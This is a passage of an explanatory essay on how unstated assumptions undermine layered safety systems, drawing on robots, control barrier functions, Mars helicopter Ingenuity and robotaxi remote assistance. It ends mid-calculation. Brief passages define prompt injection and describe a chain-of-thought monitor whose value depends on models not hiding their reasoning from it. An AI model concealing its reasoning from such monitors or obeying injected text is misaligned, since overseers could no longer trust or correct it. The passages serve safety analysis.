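# How unstated assumptions leak between components of layered AI safety architectures

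## What layered safety architectures are and how their layers depend on each other

A layered safety architecture puts several safeguards between a machine and the harm it could do, so that an accident can happen only if more than one fails. Engineers call this principle defence in depth. Chemical plants and aircraft have long relied on it, and robots, self-driving cars and AI systems now do too. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), AI developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring to limit the damage when one fails.

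Safety architectures have several layers because no safeguard works every time and because safeguards at different points catch different problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of protections for AI agents, gives the example of an attacker who has poisoned the data an agent perceives. Checking the agent's actions cannot fully undo the poisoning, but the actions would still need checking even if the data were clean.

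Layers can also fail because they depend on each other. The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, had many protective layers. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, recounts how poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure undermined them so much that the plant had turned some of them off, including refrigeration. Turning off the refrigeration also removed a condition that any other safeguard designed for cold tanks relied on.

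### Guarantees and assumptions

A layer is any component or procedure, human or technical, that people rely on to prevent or limit harm. A brake is a layer, and so is a manager who must approve a payment. A layer's guarantee is the result it is meant to ensure. An assumption is a condition that must be true of the other layers or the environment for the guarantee to hold. For example, a smoke alarm's guarantee of a warning depends on the assumptions that its battery is charged and that somebody is close enough to hear it. An assumption is unstated if no specification, interface or check records it. A fallback is what a system does when a layer cannot proceed safely, such as stopping or asking a person.

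Computer security traditionally makes such conditions explicit. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that a provable defence generally starts from a "security assumption", for instance that factoring large numbers is hard, or that an attacker cannot tamper with a trusted core of the system. The paper adds that it is unclear what that assumption could be for AI agents.

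*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a care robot directed by a language model to show how closely guarantees and assumptions can depend on each other. A caregiver tells the robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, bring water if needed and leave people alone during rest periods. The user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the house rules before the robot has sensed its surroundings. The operational layer then uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act under the building's current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and lets the robot use the badly lit corridor to Room 12 only below a set speed. The functional layer controls the robot's movement.

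In this architecture, each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The operational layer's guarantee holds only if the plan it receives is authorised and breaks no rules. The functional layer's guarantee holds only if the robot is inside its operational design domain, the conditions in which someone has judged it fit to operate. Bensalem and colleagues write these assumptions and guarantees as formal contracts. They say the assumptions in existing systems that combine software and machinery are typically informal.

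### Three typical stacks

A mobile robot, such as one that carries goods around a warehouse, usually has four layers. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, and a planner chooses a path and a speed. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that would lead to an unsafe state. The last layer is the emergency stop.

According to the trade site USA Automation, safety laser scanners can monitor two zones around a robot. A person in the outer zone makes the robot slow down, and a person in the inner zone makes it stop. The system calculates the stopping distance from the robot's speed, so the protection depends on measuring that speed accurately. The emergency stop is much cruder. According to MiR's *Safety functions overview*, pressing the button on one of the company's mobile robots cuts power to the motors and engages spring-applied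 brakes. The robot then stays put until someone releases every button and presses restart. This guarantees a halt but assumes that halting is safe, which it usually is in a warehouse. In *A microservice based control architecture for mobile robots in safety-critical applications*, Schrick, Hinckeldeyn and colleagues (2025) argue that emergency braking alone is not enough for robots in public space. One possible reason is that a delivery robot that brakes halfway across a road would be left standing in traffic.

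Driverless cars have a similar but larger stack. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates a trajectory for the car. A separate onboard layer then validates the trajectory. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer is independent and checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks that go straight from sensor data to steering commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Thirumalai is judging his competitors'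 approach, but his account explains why Waymo has the extra layer.

Waymo's validation layer may not be fully independent of the driving model it checks. In Waymo's 2025 description, the driving model produces "signals for trajectory validation" alongside the trajectories. If the validation layer uses those signals, part of its guarantee assumes that the model has described the scene correctly. Waymo may well have other checks for this, but anyone assessing the layer's independence would want to know which inputs it shares with the model.

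People provide a further layer behind the validation layer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They do not watch the cars continuously. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, an assistant answers with information or a suggestion, and the car's own software decides whether to use it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has a similar arrangement. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that a missing answer should not affect the truck's safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

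That stopping manoeuvre is the last layer. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under the accompanying guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the car should end up stationary with its parking brake on, but it may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot. Some of these places are safer than others.

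An LLM agent is a large language model that acts through tools such as email, code execution or web services. Its innermost safety layer is trained behaviour. Developers may train a model to refuse harmful prompts and then filter its inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Filtering tool results matters because of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the data it reads, such as a web page or an email, as instructions. Permissions limit which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, and a person has to approve some actions first. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) includes all of these layers in its minimal stack for agents in production, with human review mandatory for irreversible actions.

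Here too, each layer depends on its neighbours. A person who approves an action relies on the on-screen description matching what the agent will do. A later check may treat an earlier check's approval as proof that the input is harmless. *AgentWard* (2026), a design for defending autonomous agents, tries to avoid this by not letting layers rely solely on earlier layers' "allow" decisions. It also lets later layers reuse risk labels and analysis results from earlier ones, which is efficient but brings back some of the dependence.

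Some developers do state an assumption and test it. OpenAI's layers include a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitor is useful only if models cannot reshape that text to hide what they are doing. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports how often 13 models obeyed instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. No frontier model did so more than 15.4% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instruction is only a proxy for deliberate concealment. Later models may do better, and OpenAI planned to report the same measurement for future models.

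### When every component meets its specification

The remedy for an accident in a layered system depends on what went wrong. In the simplest case, a component fails to meet its own specification. Leveson notes that before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City oil refinery, alarms and level sensors in the unit were not working because the company had deferred maintenance. Better parts, more maintenance and regular testing address this kind of failure.

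In other cases an assumption is recorded, but nobody checks that it still holds, or nobody acts when it does not. Texas City comes close to this as well, because company audits had identified serious risks and the company did not intervene. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people among the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk. More analysis would not have helped much in either case, because people already knew of the risks and their organisations did not act.

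Unstated assumptions cause harm in a third way, when every component meets its specification but the combination is still unsafe. Thomas (2016) gives an example from the lithium battery fires on the Boeing 787 airliner. One module monitored the battery bay for smoke and controlled the fans and ducts for blowing it overboard. A power unit monitored battery voltage and, when it was low, shut down various electronics, including the ventilation. When a battery failed, the power unit shut down the ventilation as designed, and the smoke could no longer be sent outside the cabin. The smoke module's guarantee that smoke would leave the aircraft depended on the assumption that its fans had power, and the power unit broke that assumption. Thomas notes that the software satisfied all its requirements.

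The environment can break an assumption too. *STAMP Intro* (2019), a set of slides on accident analysis, describes an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. Its software prevented the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft on the ground, from activating in the air. This was harmless only if the software could tell when the aircraft had landed. Partly because the tyres were skimming on water, the software registered the aircraft as still flying. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

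The requirements did fail in these cases. Thomas says this about the 787, and Leveson traces most software-related losses to requirements that rest on wrong or incomplete assumptions, or that leave some conditions unhandled. But knowing this doesn't much help a team testing its own component, because the team will compare the component with the faulty requirement and find that it passes. On the 787, it isn't obvious which requirement was at fault, because shedding load when a battery runs low and clearing smoke with fans are both sensible, and the mistake was in how they combined.

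Kroll and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that benchmark scores, robustness tests and alignment measurements describe properties of components, which are necessary but not enough to establish that the whole system is safe. They also criticise the "Swiss cheese model", which pictures layers as slices whose holes only occasionally line up, for treating failures as random. Their argument draws more on past disasters than on measurements of AI systems, so it is better evidence that AI systems can have this kind of accident than of how often they do.

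### An example robot and six kinds of assumption

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates these dependencies. It carries boxes along a corridor at 1.5 metres per second, roughly walking pace. When it brakes, it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second (1.5 m/s²). A range sensor on the front measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. A planner sets the speed, and a safety filter compares the measured distance with the robot's stopping distance and brakes when the obstacle is too close.

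The filter guarantees that the robot will stop before it hits a stationary obstacle ahead. Its specification might well include the top speed and braking rate, but it might not include the requirements that the floor be dry, that the sensor detect glass, or that the robot's load stay within a certain weight. The robot could therefore still hit someone even if the filter passed every test its makers set.

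Six kinds of assumption come up repeatedly in stacks like these:

- A layer that acts on data from another layer needs those data to be accurate and recent enough to describe the world as it is now.
- A layer that hands a problem to a fallback needs the fallback to work, which may mean that a person answers in time or that there is somewhere safe to stop.
- A filter that approves a message or command protects the system only if the component that receives it reads it in the same way.
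- A designer may leave out a limit, such as a maximum speed or a ban on deleting files, in the belief that another layer enforces it.
- A guarantee that engineers established by testing holds for the components they tested with, and Leveson observes that most accidents follow some change, planned or not, in the assumptions behind a design.
- An estimate of how much protection several layers give together often assumes that they fail independently, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that only then can one multiply the layers' miss rates to get the chance that an attack passes them all.

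## Safety filters that depend on accurate and timely state estimates

To keep its guarantee, the warehouse robot's filter has to brake while there is still enough room to stop. The distance the robot needs is

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the robot's speed and a is its braking rate. The delay τ (tau) runs from the moment the sensor takes a reading to the moment the brakes start to slow the robot. The robot travels vτ metres during this delay and another v²/(2a) metres while braking. The range error e is the most the sensor can overstate the distance to the obstacle.

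At 1.5 m/s and a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², the braking term is 0.75 m. Suppose the engineers measure a delay of 0.1 seconds and a range error of 0.1 m. The robot then needs 0.15 + 0.75 + 0.10 = 1.00 m, so they set the filter to brake when the measured distance drops to 1.00 m. Later the perception software becomes slower, which raises the delay to 0.4 seconds, and worse lighting raises the range error to 0.3 m. The robot now needs 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.65 m. If the filter still brakes at 1.00 m, these are the worst cases:

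| Delay | Range error | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.1 m | 1.00 m | none (it just stops in time) |
| 0.1 s | 0.3 m | 1.20 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 0.1 m | 1.45 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.4 s | 0.3 m | 1.65 m | 1.4 m/s |

In the last row, the delay and the error use up 0.90 m of the 1.00 m, so the robot brakes over only the final 0.10 m. The filter's code is correct in every row, but its guarantee assumed that readings would be recent and accurate enough, and the perception layer did not meet that condition. The filter could not have detected this from the readings alone, because a reading of 1.00 m looks the same however old or wrong it is. A timestamp on each reading would expose the delay but not the error. With a written contract between the two layers, the perception team would at least know which limits they have to keep.

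### How a control barrier function works

A fixed braking distance is enough for one robot driving straight at one obstacle. For machines that steer, balance or fly, researchers often build the filter from a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that measures how far the system is from danger when it is in state x, which includes quantities such as its position and speed. Engineers choose h to be positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states, so the safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. For the warehouse robot, h can be the distance D to the obstacle.

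The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x)

The constant k is positive. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary but prevents it from falling at the boundary. If the planner commands the robot's speed u directly, D shrinks at the rate u, and the condition becomes u ≤ kD. With k = 1 per second, the robot may drive at its full 1.5 m/s when the obstacle is at least 1.5 m away, but at no more than 0.5 m/s when the obstacle is 0.5 m away.

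The filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s with the obstacle 0.8 m away, the filter sends 0.8 m/s to the motors. If the obstacle is 2 m away, the filter does not change the command. A more complicated machine has several commands to adjust at once, so its filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes this method.

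The proof that the system stays in the safe set takes only a few lines. Multiply h by exp(kt), which is always positive. The product changes at the rate exp(kt)·(dh/dt + kh), and the filter's condition keeps the bracket at zero or above. The product therefore never decreases, which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−kt)

If the system starts in the safe set, h(0) is at least zero, so h(t) never becomes negative. Control theorists call this property forward invariance. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the same linear condition and notes that its results also hold if a more general increasing function of h replaces kh.

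### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the condition holds for the true state, but the robot's filter has only a sensor reading. If the reading is 0.3 m longer than the true distance D, the filter allows any speed up to k(D + 0.3). The proof then guarantees only that D + 0.3 stays above zero, so D can still reach zero. With k = 1, the robot could reach the obstacle at 0.3 m/s.

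Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, drove a real Segway at 1 m/s towards a line it was not supposed to cross, using a camera system to estimate its position. With a safety filter that made no allowance for measurement error, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds. Its estimated position stayed on the safe side throughout, so the filter's own data showed no violation.

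The filter also needs an accurate model of how the machine responds to commands to predict dh/dt. Suppose the warehouse robot rolls down a slight ramp 0.1 m/s faster than commanded. The same proof then gives only h ≥ −0.1/k, so with k = 1 the robot could go 10 cm past the boundary. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) treats the general case. With disturbances, the filter keeps the system in a "relaxation" of the original safe set, so the robot could still hit a wall at the original boundary.

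The condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals. Between checks the robot keeps following the last command, and at 1.5 m/s it covers 15 cm in a tenth of a second. The filter must also finish its calculation before the next command is due. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) tested a tracked robot on which the calculation took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available. Another program that held up the processor for more than about 7 milliseconds would have made the filter late.

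Finally, the motors and brakes must be able to carry out the command. If the engineers chose k = 3 for the warehouse robot, the filter would let it drive at full speed until the obstacle was 0.5 m away, but its brakes need 0.75 m to stop it. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that the optimisation problem may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the actuators' limits.

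Engineers often let a safety filter violate its safety condition at a high mathematical penalty, so that it returns a command even when no command satisfies the condition. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a filter does not necessarily enforce the safety condition. Unless the filter reports when it has relaxed the condition, the layers that receive its commands cannot distinguish a safe command from the least bad one available.

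A poor choice of h can cause a similar problem even with unlimited motor power. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the command must directly affect the rate of change of h. If the planner controls the robot's acceleration instead of its speed, h = D does not meet this requirement, because the distance shrinks at the robot's current speed whatever its current acceleration. Choosing h = D − v²/(2a) solves the problem, because braking as hard as possible then keeps h constant. Here v²/(2a) is the braking distance from the stopping-distance formula, so h is the distance that would remain if the robot braked to a stop now.

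### Adding a margin for estimation error

Dean and colleagues proposed a measurement-robust control barrier function, which makes the condition stricter to allow for errors in the state estimate. The filter has an estimate x̂ of the true state x, and the method assumes that the two never differ by more than a known bound ε. To see how the margin works, split the rate of change of h into a part F(x) that doesn't depend on the command and a part G(x)u that does. With the linear form of the condition used above, the robust version is

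F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε·(L_F + k·L_h + L_G·‖u‖) ≥ −k·h(x̂)

L_F, L_h and L_G are limits on how fast F, h and G can change as the state changes, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. An error of size ε can change the result by at most the subtracted term. If the estimate satisfies the condition with that much margin, the true state satisfies the original condition, so the earlier proof applies. The margin is zero when ε is zero, and it grows with the size of the command because the filter multiplies any error in G by u.

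For the warehouse robot with h = D, most of these terms drop out, and the condition becomes u ≤ k(D̂ − ε), where D̂ is the measured distance. The filter subtracts the largest possible error, ε, from the reading before it sets the speed limit. With ε = 0.3 m and k = 1, a reading of 1.0 m allows 0.7 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s. The same margin can also account for delay, since a reading that is 0.4 seconds old can overstate the distance by another 0.6 m at full speed.

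The margin adds the assumption that the robot can reverse and that nobody is standing behind it. When the reading is below ε, the speed limit becomes negative and the robot has to back away, which is unsafe if either condition fails.

Dean and colleagues also derived, for each state, the largest estimation error at which a command satisfying the robust condition is guaranteed to exist. A team training a camera-based perception system can use these error limits as accuracy targets and to decide where to collect the most data. In a simulation, they trained a model on 800 images to estimate a Segway's position and tilt. The Segway left its safe set with a standard filter but stayed within it with the robust filter.

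### What the margin costs

A larger margin makes a robot slower or forces it to take a longer route. Daş and colleagues measured this effect with a tracked robot on a raised concrete platform. The robot had to follow a winding path past two obstacles without falling off, and it estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors. With the margin set to zero, it fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. With a fixed margin, the robot stayed safe but spent 35.8 seconds away from its intended path. A margin that adapted to the current uncertainty cut this to 16.6 seconds and kept the robot safe.

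Another version of the filter used a margin that depended only on how close the robot was to the boundary. This version was safe in simulation, where the error bound stayed constant. On the real robot, the uncertainty changed over time, and the robot broke the safety limit. The filter needed a constant error bound, which the simulation had supplied, so its success there was little evidence that it would be safe on the real robot.

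*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared more methods, with 1,000 simulated runs per method at each error level. In one set of simulations, a quadrotor drone had to fly past an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. At the higher of the two tabulated error levels, the standard filter failed in 17.7% of runs, and the adaptive method from Daş and colleagues, which had done best on the tracked robot, failed in 15.7%. A method designed to be safe for every position the drone might be in had no failures but ran out of time in 2% of runs. Methods of this kind can have difficulty selecting a side when the estimate leaves it unclear which way around the obstacle is safe.

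That method was also slow, taking about 45 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, compared with 0.47 for the standard filter. It could not have run in the tracked robot's 20-millisecond control loop, so solving the accuracy problem this way can create a timing problem. Rober and colleagues' own two methods had no failures and took 2.27 and 0.57 milliseconds. The faster one replaces part of the calculation with a neural network and has no formal safety guarantee.

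Rober and colleagues then tested the faster method on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. The robot underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm to its position estimate. It entered the forbidden zone around an obstacle in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none of ten with the new one. That difference is weak evidence on its own, but the cause is clear from the recorded paths. In one failed trial, the robot was much further along than its estimate indicated and ran into the second obstacle.

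These margins are reliable only if the actual error stays within the assumed bound. Rober and colleagues set their bound to cover the sideways error they had added and the drift they had measured in earlier test runs. Cosner and colleagues used an external motion-capture system to find a bound of 0.4 m, and with it their Segway stayed behind the line. A slippery floor or a darker room could make either bound too small, and the filter would keep using it.

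Daş and colleagues instead took the bound from the position estimator's 95% confidence interval while the robot was running. This adapts to changing conditions, but even a correct 95% interval misses the true position about one time in twenty. The same software also produces both the position estimate and the bound on its error, so a single fault could corrupt both. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learn a bound from data in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*.

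Even a carefully chosen error bound can be slightly too small. In Dean and colleagues' simulation with learned vision, the robust filter allowed for an error of up to 0.2, but the largest error in that run was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, although the theorem briefly did not guarantee it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) offers a version of the filter that does not require engineers to know the size of the error in advance. According to Daş and colleagues, however, if the error is too large for the chosen margin, this version guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged set, whose size depends on the error. Engineers can therefore run the filter without a bound, but they still need one to know how far past the original boundary the robot might go.

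### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Ingenuity Mars helicopter similarly depended on its state estimates. Signals take at least five minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer it in flight. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed with the Real-time Mode-aware Dataflow* (2025), the helicopter estimated its current state from earlier sensor measurements using dead reckoning, a method whose errors build up over time. To correct these errors, its software compared the positions of ground features between camera images.

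NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how a timing fault destabilized the Mars helicopter Ingenuity on its sixth flight, in May 2021. About 54 seconds after take-off, a fault in the camera's data pipeline lost a single image and gave every later image the wrong timestamp. The navigation software could guarantee good corrections only if it knew when the camera had taken each picture, and the image pipeline broke that assumption. The pictures were fine, but the software kept correcting for errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth. It still landed safely. The camera took 30 pictures a second, according to Spaceflight Now's *Mars helicopter 'muscles through' navigation glitch on sixth flight*, so if the timestamps were off by one picture, the error was only about 33 milliseconds.

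The terrain caused the final failure. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that engineers had designed the navigation system for flat terrain with plenty of pebbles to track. By the end of its mission, Ingenuity was flying over steep, smooth sand ripples. SpaceNews reports from the investigators' briefing that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, in December 2023. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, but did not appear to be damaged.

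Flight 72, on January 18, 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter and find its location. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. JPL's most likely explanation is that its velocity estimates were then so poor that the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple at high sideways speed. The impact made it pitch and roll sharply, which overloaded the fast-spinning rotor blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so violently that the rest of one blade tore off, and the resulting demand for power cut off communications.

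Investigators are less certain about the final moments. Project officials first suspected that the blades broke by striking the ground, but later analysis pointed to bending loads from the landing. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data and that this one was the most likely. According to SpaceNews, fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 could instead have made the blades break just before landing.

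In JPL's likely scenario, two guarantees failed in turn because their assumptions did not hold. The navigation system was guaranteed to estimate velocity well enough for landing if the ground had enough visible texture, and the helicopter's structure was guaranteed to survive touchdown if it landed slowly enough. The terrain had too little texture, so the velocity estimate was poor and the helicopter landed too fast. The landing loaded the blades beyond their design limits, so they could fail without being defective.

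The designers knew about the terrain assumption, and the team had a warning from the two previous flights. Continuing to fly was still reasonable, because Ingenuity was an experimental aircraft that NASA had built for up to five flights, and it had already made 71. But once it was flying over smooth sand, its fallback was to land, and a safe landing needed the same velocity estimate that had just failed.

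## Fallbacks that depend on a human answer or a safe stop

Ingenuity had to land when its navigation failed, because no answer from Earth could have reached it in time. Machines on Earth usually have better options. A driverless car can ask a person for help when its software cannot handle something, and a robot that detects a fault can stop moving. Engineers rely on these fallbacks to cover whatever the other layers cannot. But asking for help works only if somebody answers correctly and in time, and stopping works only if the machine is harmless once it has stopped.

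### Getting an answer in time

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some stood waiting for answers and added to the traffic jams.

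Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more at the peak of the outage. The commission counts a stop only if the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, and in the rest people had to retrieve it manually. Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the outage zone between noon and 11 p.m., according to The Voice of San Francisco, so some must have stopped more than once.

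The confirmation check guaranteed that a person would look at a doubtful intersection before the car crossed it. This guarantee depended on an assistant being free, an assumption that failed when the rest of the fleet asked for help at the same time. Waymo says it introduced the check out of caution in its early deployment and that the check had worked in smaller outages. In February 2026, Waymo had one assistant on duty for about every 43 cars. That may be plenty when cars need help at different times, but one blackout can make hundreds of them need it at once.

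A simple queue with invented numbers shows how quickly waits can grow. Suppose that 40 assistants take 30 seconds over each request. Each of them answers two a minute, so together they clear 80 a minute. If 120 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes 400 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 400/80 = 5 minutes. In general, if λ (lambda) requests arrive per minute, the assistants can clear μ (mu) per minute, and the surge lasts T minutes, the wait at the end of the surge is

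wait = (λ/μ − 1)·T

whenever λ is larger than μ. The table applies this to surges of ten minutes. The last column gives the time the assistants would need to clear the queue if demand then fell to 60 requests a minute.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | none | none |
| 80 | 0 | none | none |
| 100 | 200 | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
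| 120 | 400 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 160 | 800 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

The calculation assumes that requests arrive evenly. If they arrived at random, some cars would wait even at slightly under 80 requests a minute. A company that tested this system at 60 requests a minute would find that nearly every car got an answer at once, and might not realise that doubling the demand would leave hundreds of cars standing in the road. At 120 requests a minute, the wait would reach two minutes by the fourth minute of the surge. All 720 cars that asked in the remaining six minutes would wait long enough to count as stopped under the California commission's definition.

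In a real city, stopped cars can also block each other, as some robotaxis did during the blackout, according to Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. A blocked car can't follow an assistant's instruction to go until the car in front moves, so the order in which assistants take requests matters as well as how many they can handle. Smith says he has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning these requests across the industry, and that they could cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause.

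A faster connection would have made almost no difference. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies that operate automated vehicles, raises concerns about network delay. At the companies that gave a figure, the average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median for assistants abroad is 250 milliseconds, and a two-minute stop is 480 times as long. Outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the assistants could absorb without knowing how often the cars ask for help, which all seven companies refused to tell the senator.

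San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its head, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March 2026 that the department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee had spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge in assistance requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline. The hotline was a backup for cars that remote assistance had failed to move, but the same surge overwhelmed both. This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail at once for a shared reason.

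Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the blackout had exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In his view, Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they started having trouble. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

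City officials and Waymo disagree about how much warning there was. Carroll said problems with the cars began almost immediately. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the same hearing that the cars had performed well early on and that the trouble grew as the outage continued into the evening. Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is a reasonable aim in a short outage, but it meant cars kept entering intersections where they might need help.

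Waymo's main fix was to give its cars information about regional power outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This lowers λ in the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so safety at these intersections depends more on the driving software. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can manage, although Waymo's account does not give the number that an assistant had confirmed. Waymo also told city supervisors that it had set up a system for prioritising operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

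Information about power outages won't help with a surge in requests that has another cause, such as an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also bring down mobile networks, and then no number of assistants could reach the cars.

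Some systems have relied on a person to act without being asked. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. Experimental software was driving the car, with a safety driver at the wheel. The crash is among those in *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB's final report, the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path.

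The software determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 17 metres. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking therefore depended on the assumption that the driver was watching the road. She had been looking at her phone, and the software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

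### Getting the right answer

On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

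The car had correctly stopped for the school bus before it asked for help. Its guarantee of staying stopped then depended on the assumption that the assistant would answer correctly, and the assistant answered incorrectly. A request for help is meant to make the car safer when its software is unsure, but here the car would have been safer if it had waited.

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate". His office concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. There is also a more general reason for doubt, because a car asks for help when its software is uncertain. Software that cannot determine whether a bus's signals are active may also be unable to detect that the assistant's answer is wrong.

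The form of the question may also have mattered. The assistant gave a wrong fact that made an illegal manoeuvre look legal, rather than suggesting the manoeuvre itself. If Waymo's validation layer also classified the signals as inactive, passing the bus would have complied with traffic law in the layer's model of the scene. Such a check can reject a suggestion to pass a bus with active signals only if it has independent evidence that the signals are active.

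A car's software could instead weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 90% and that assistants get this question wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

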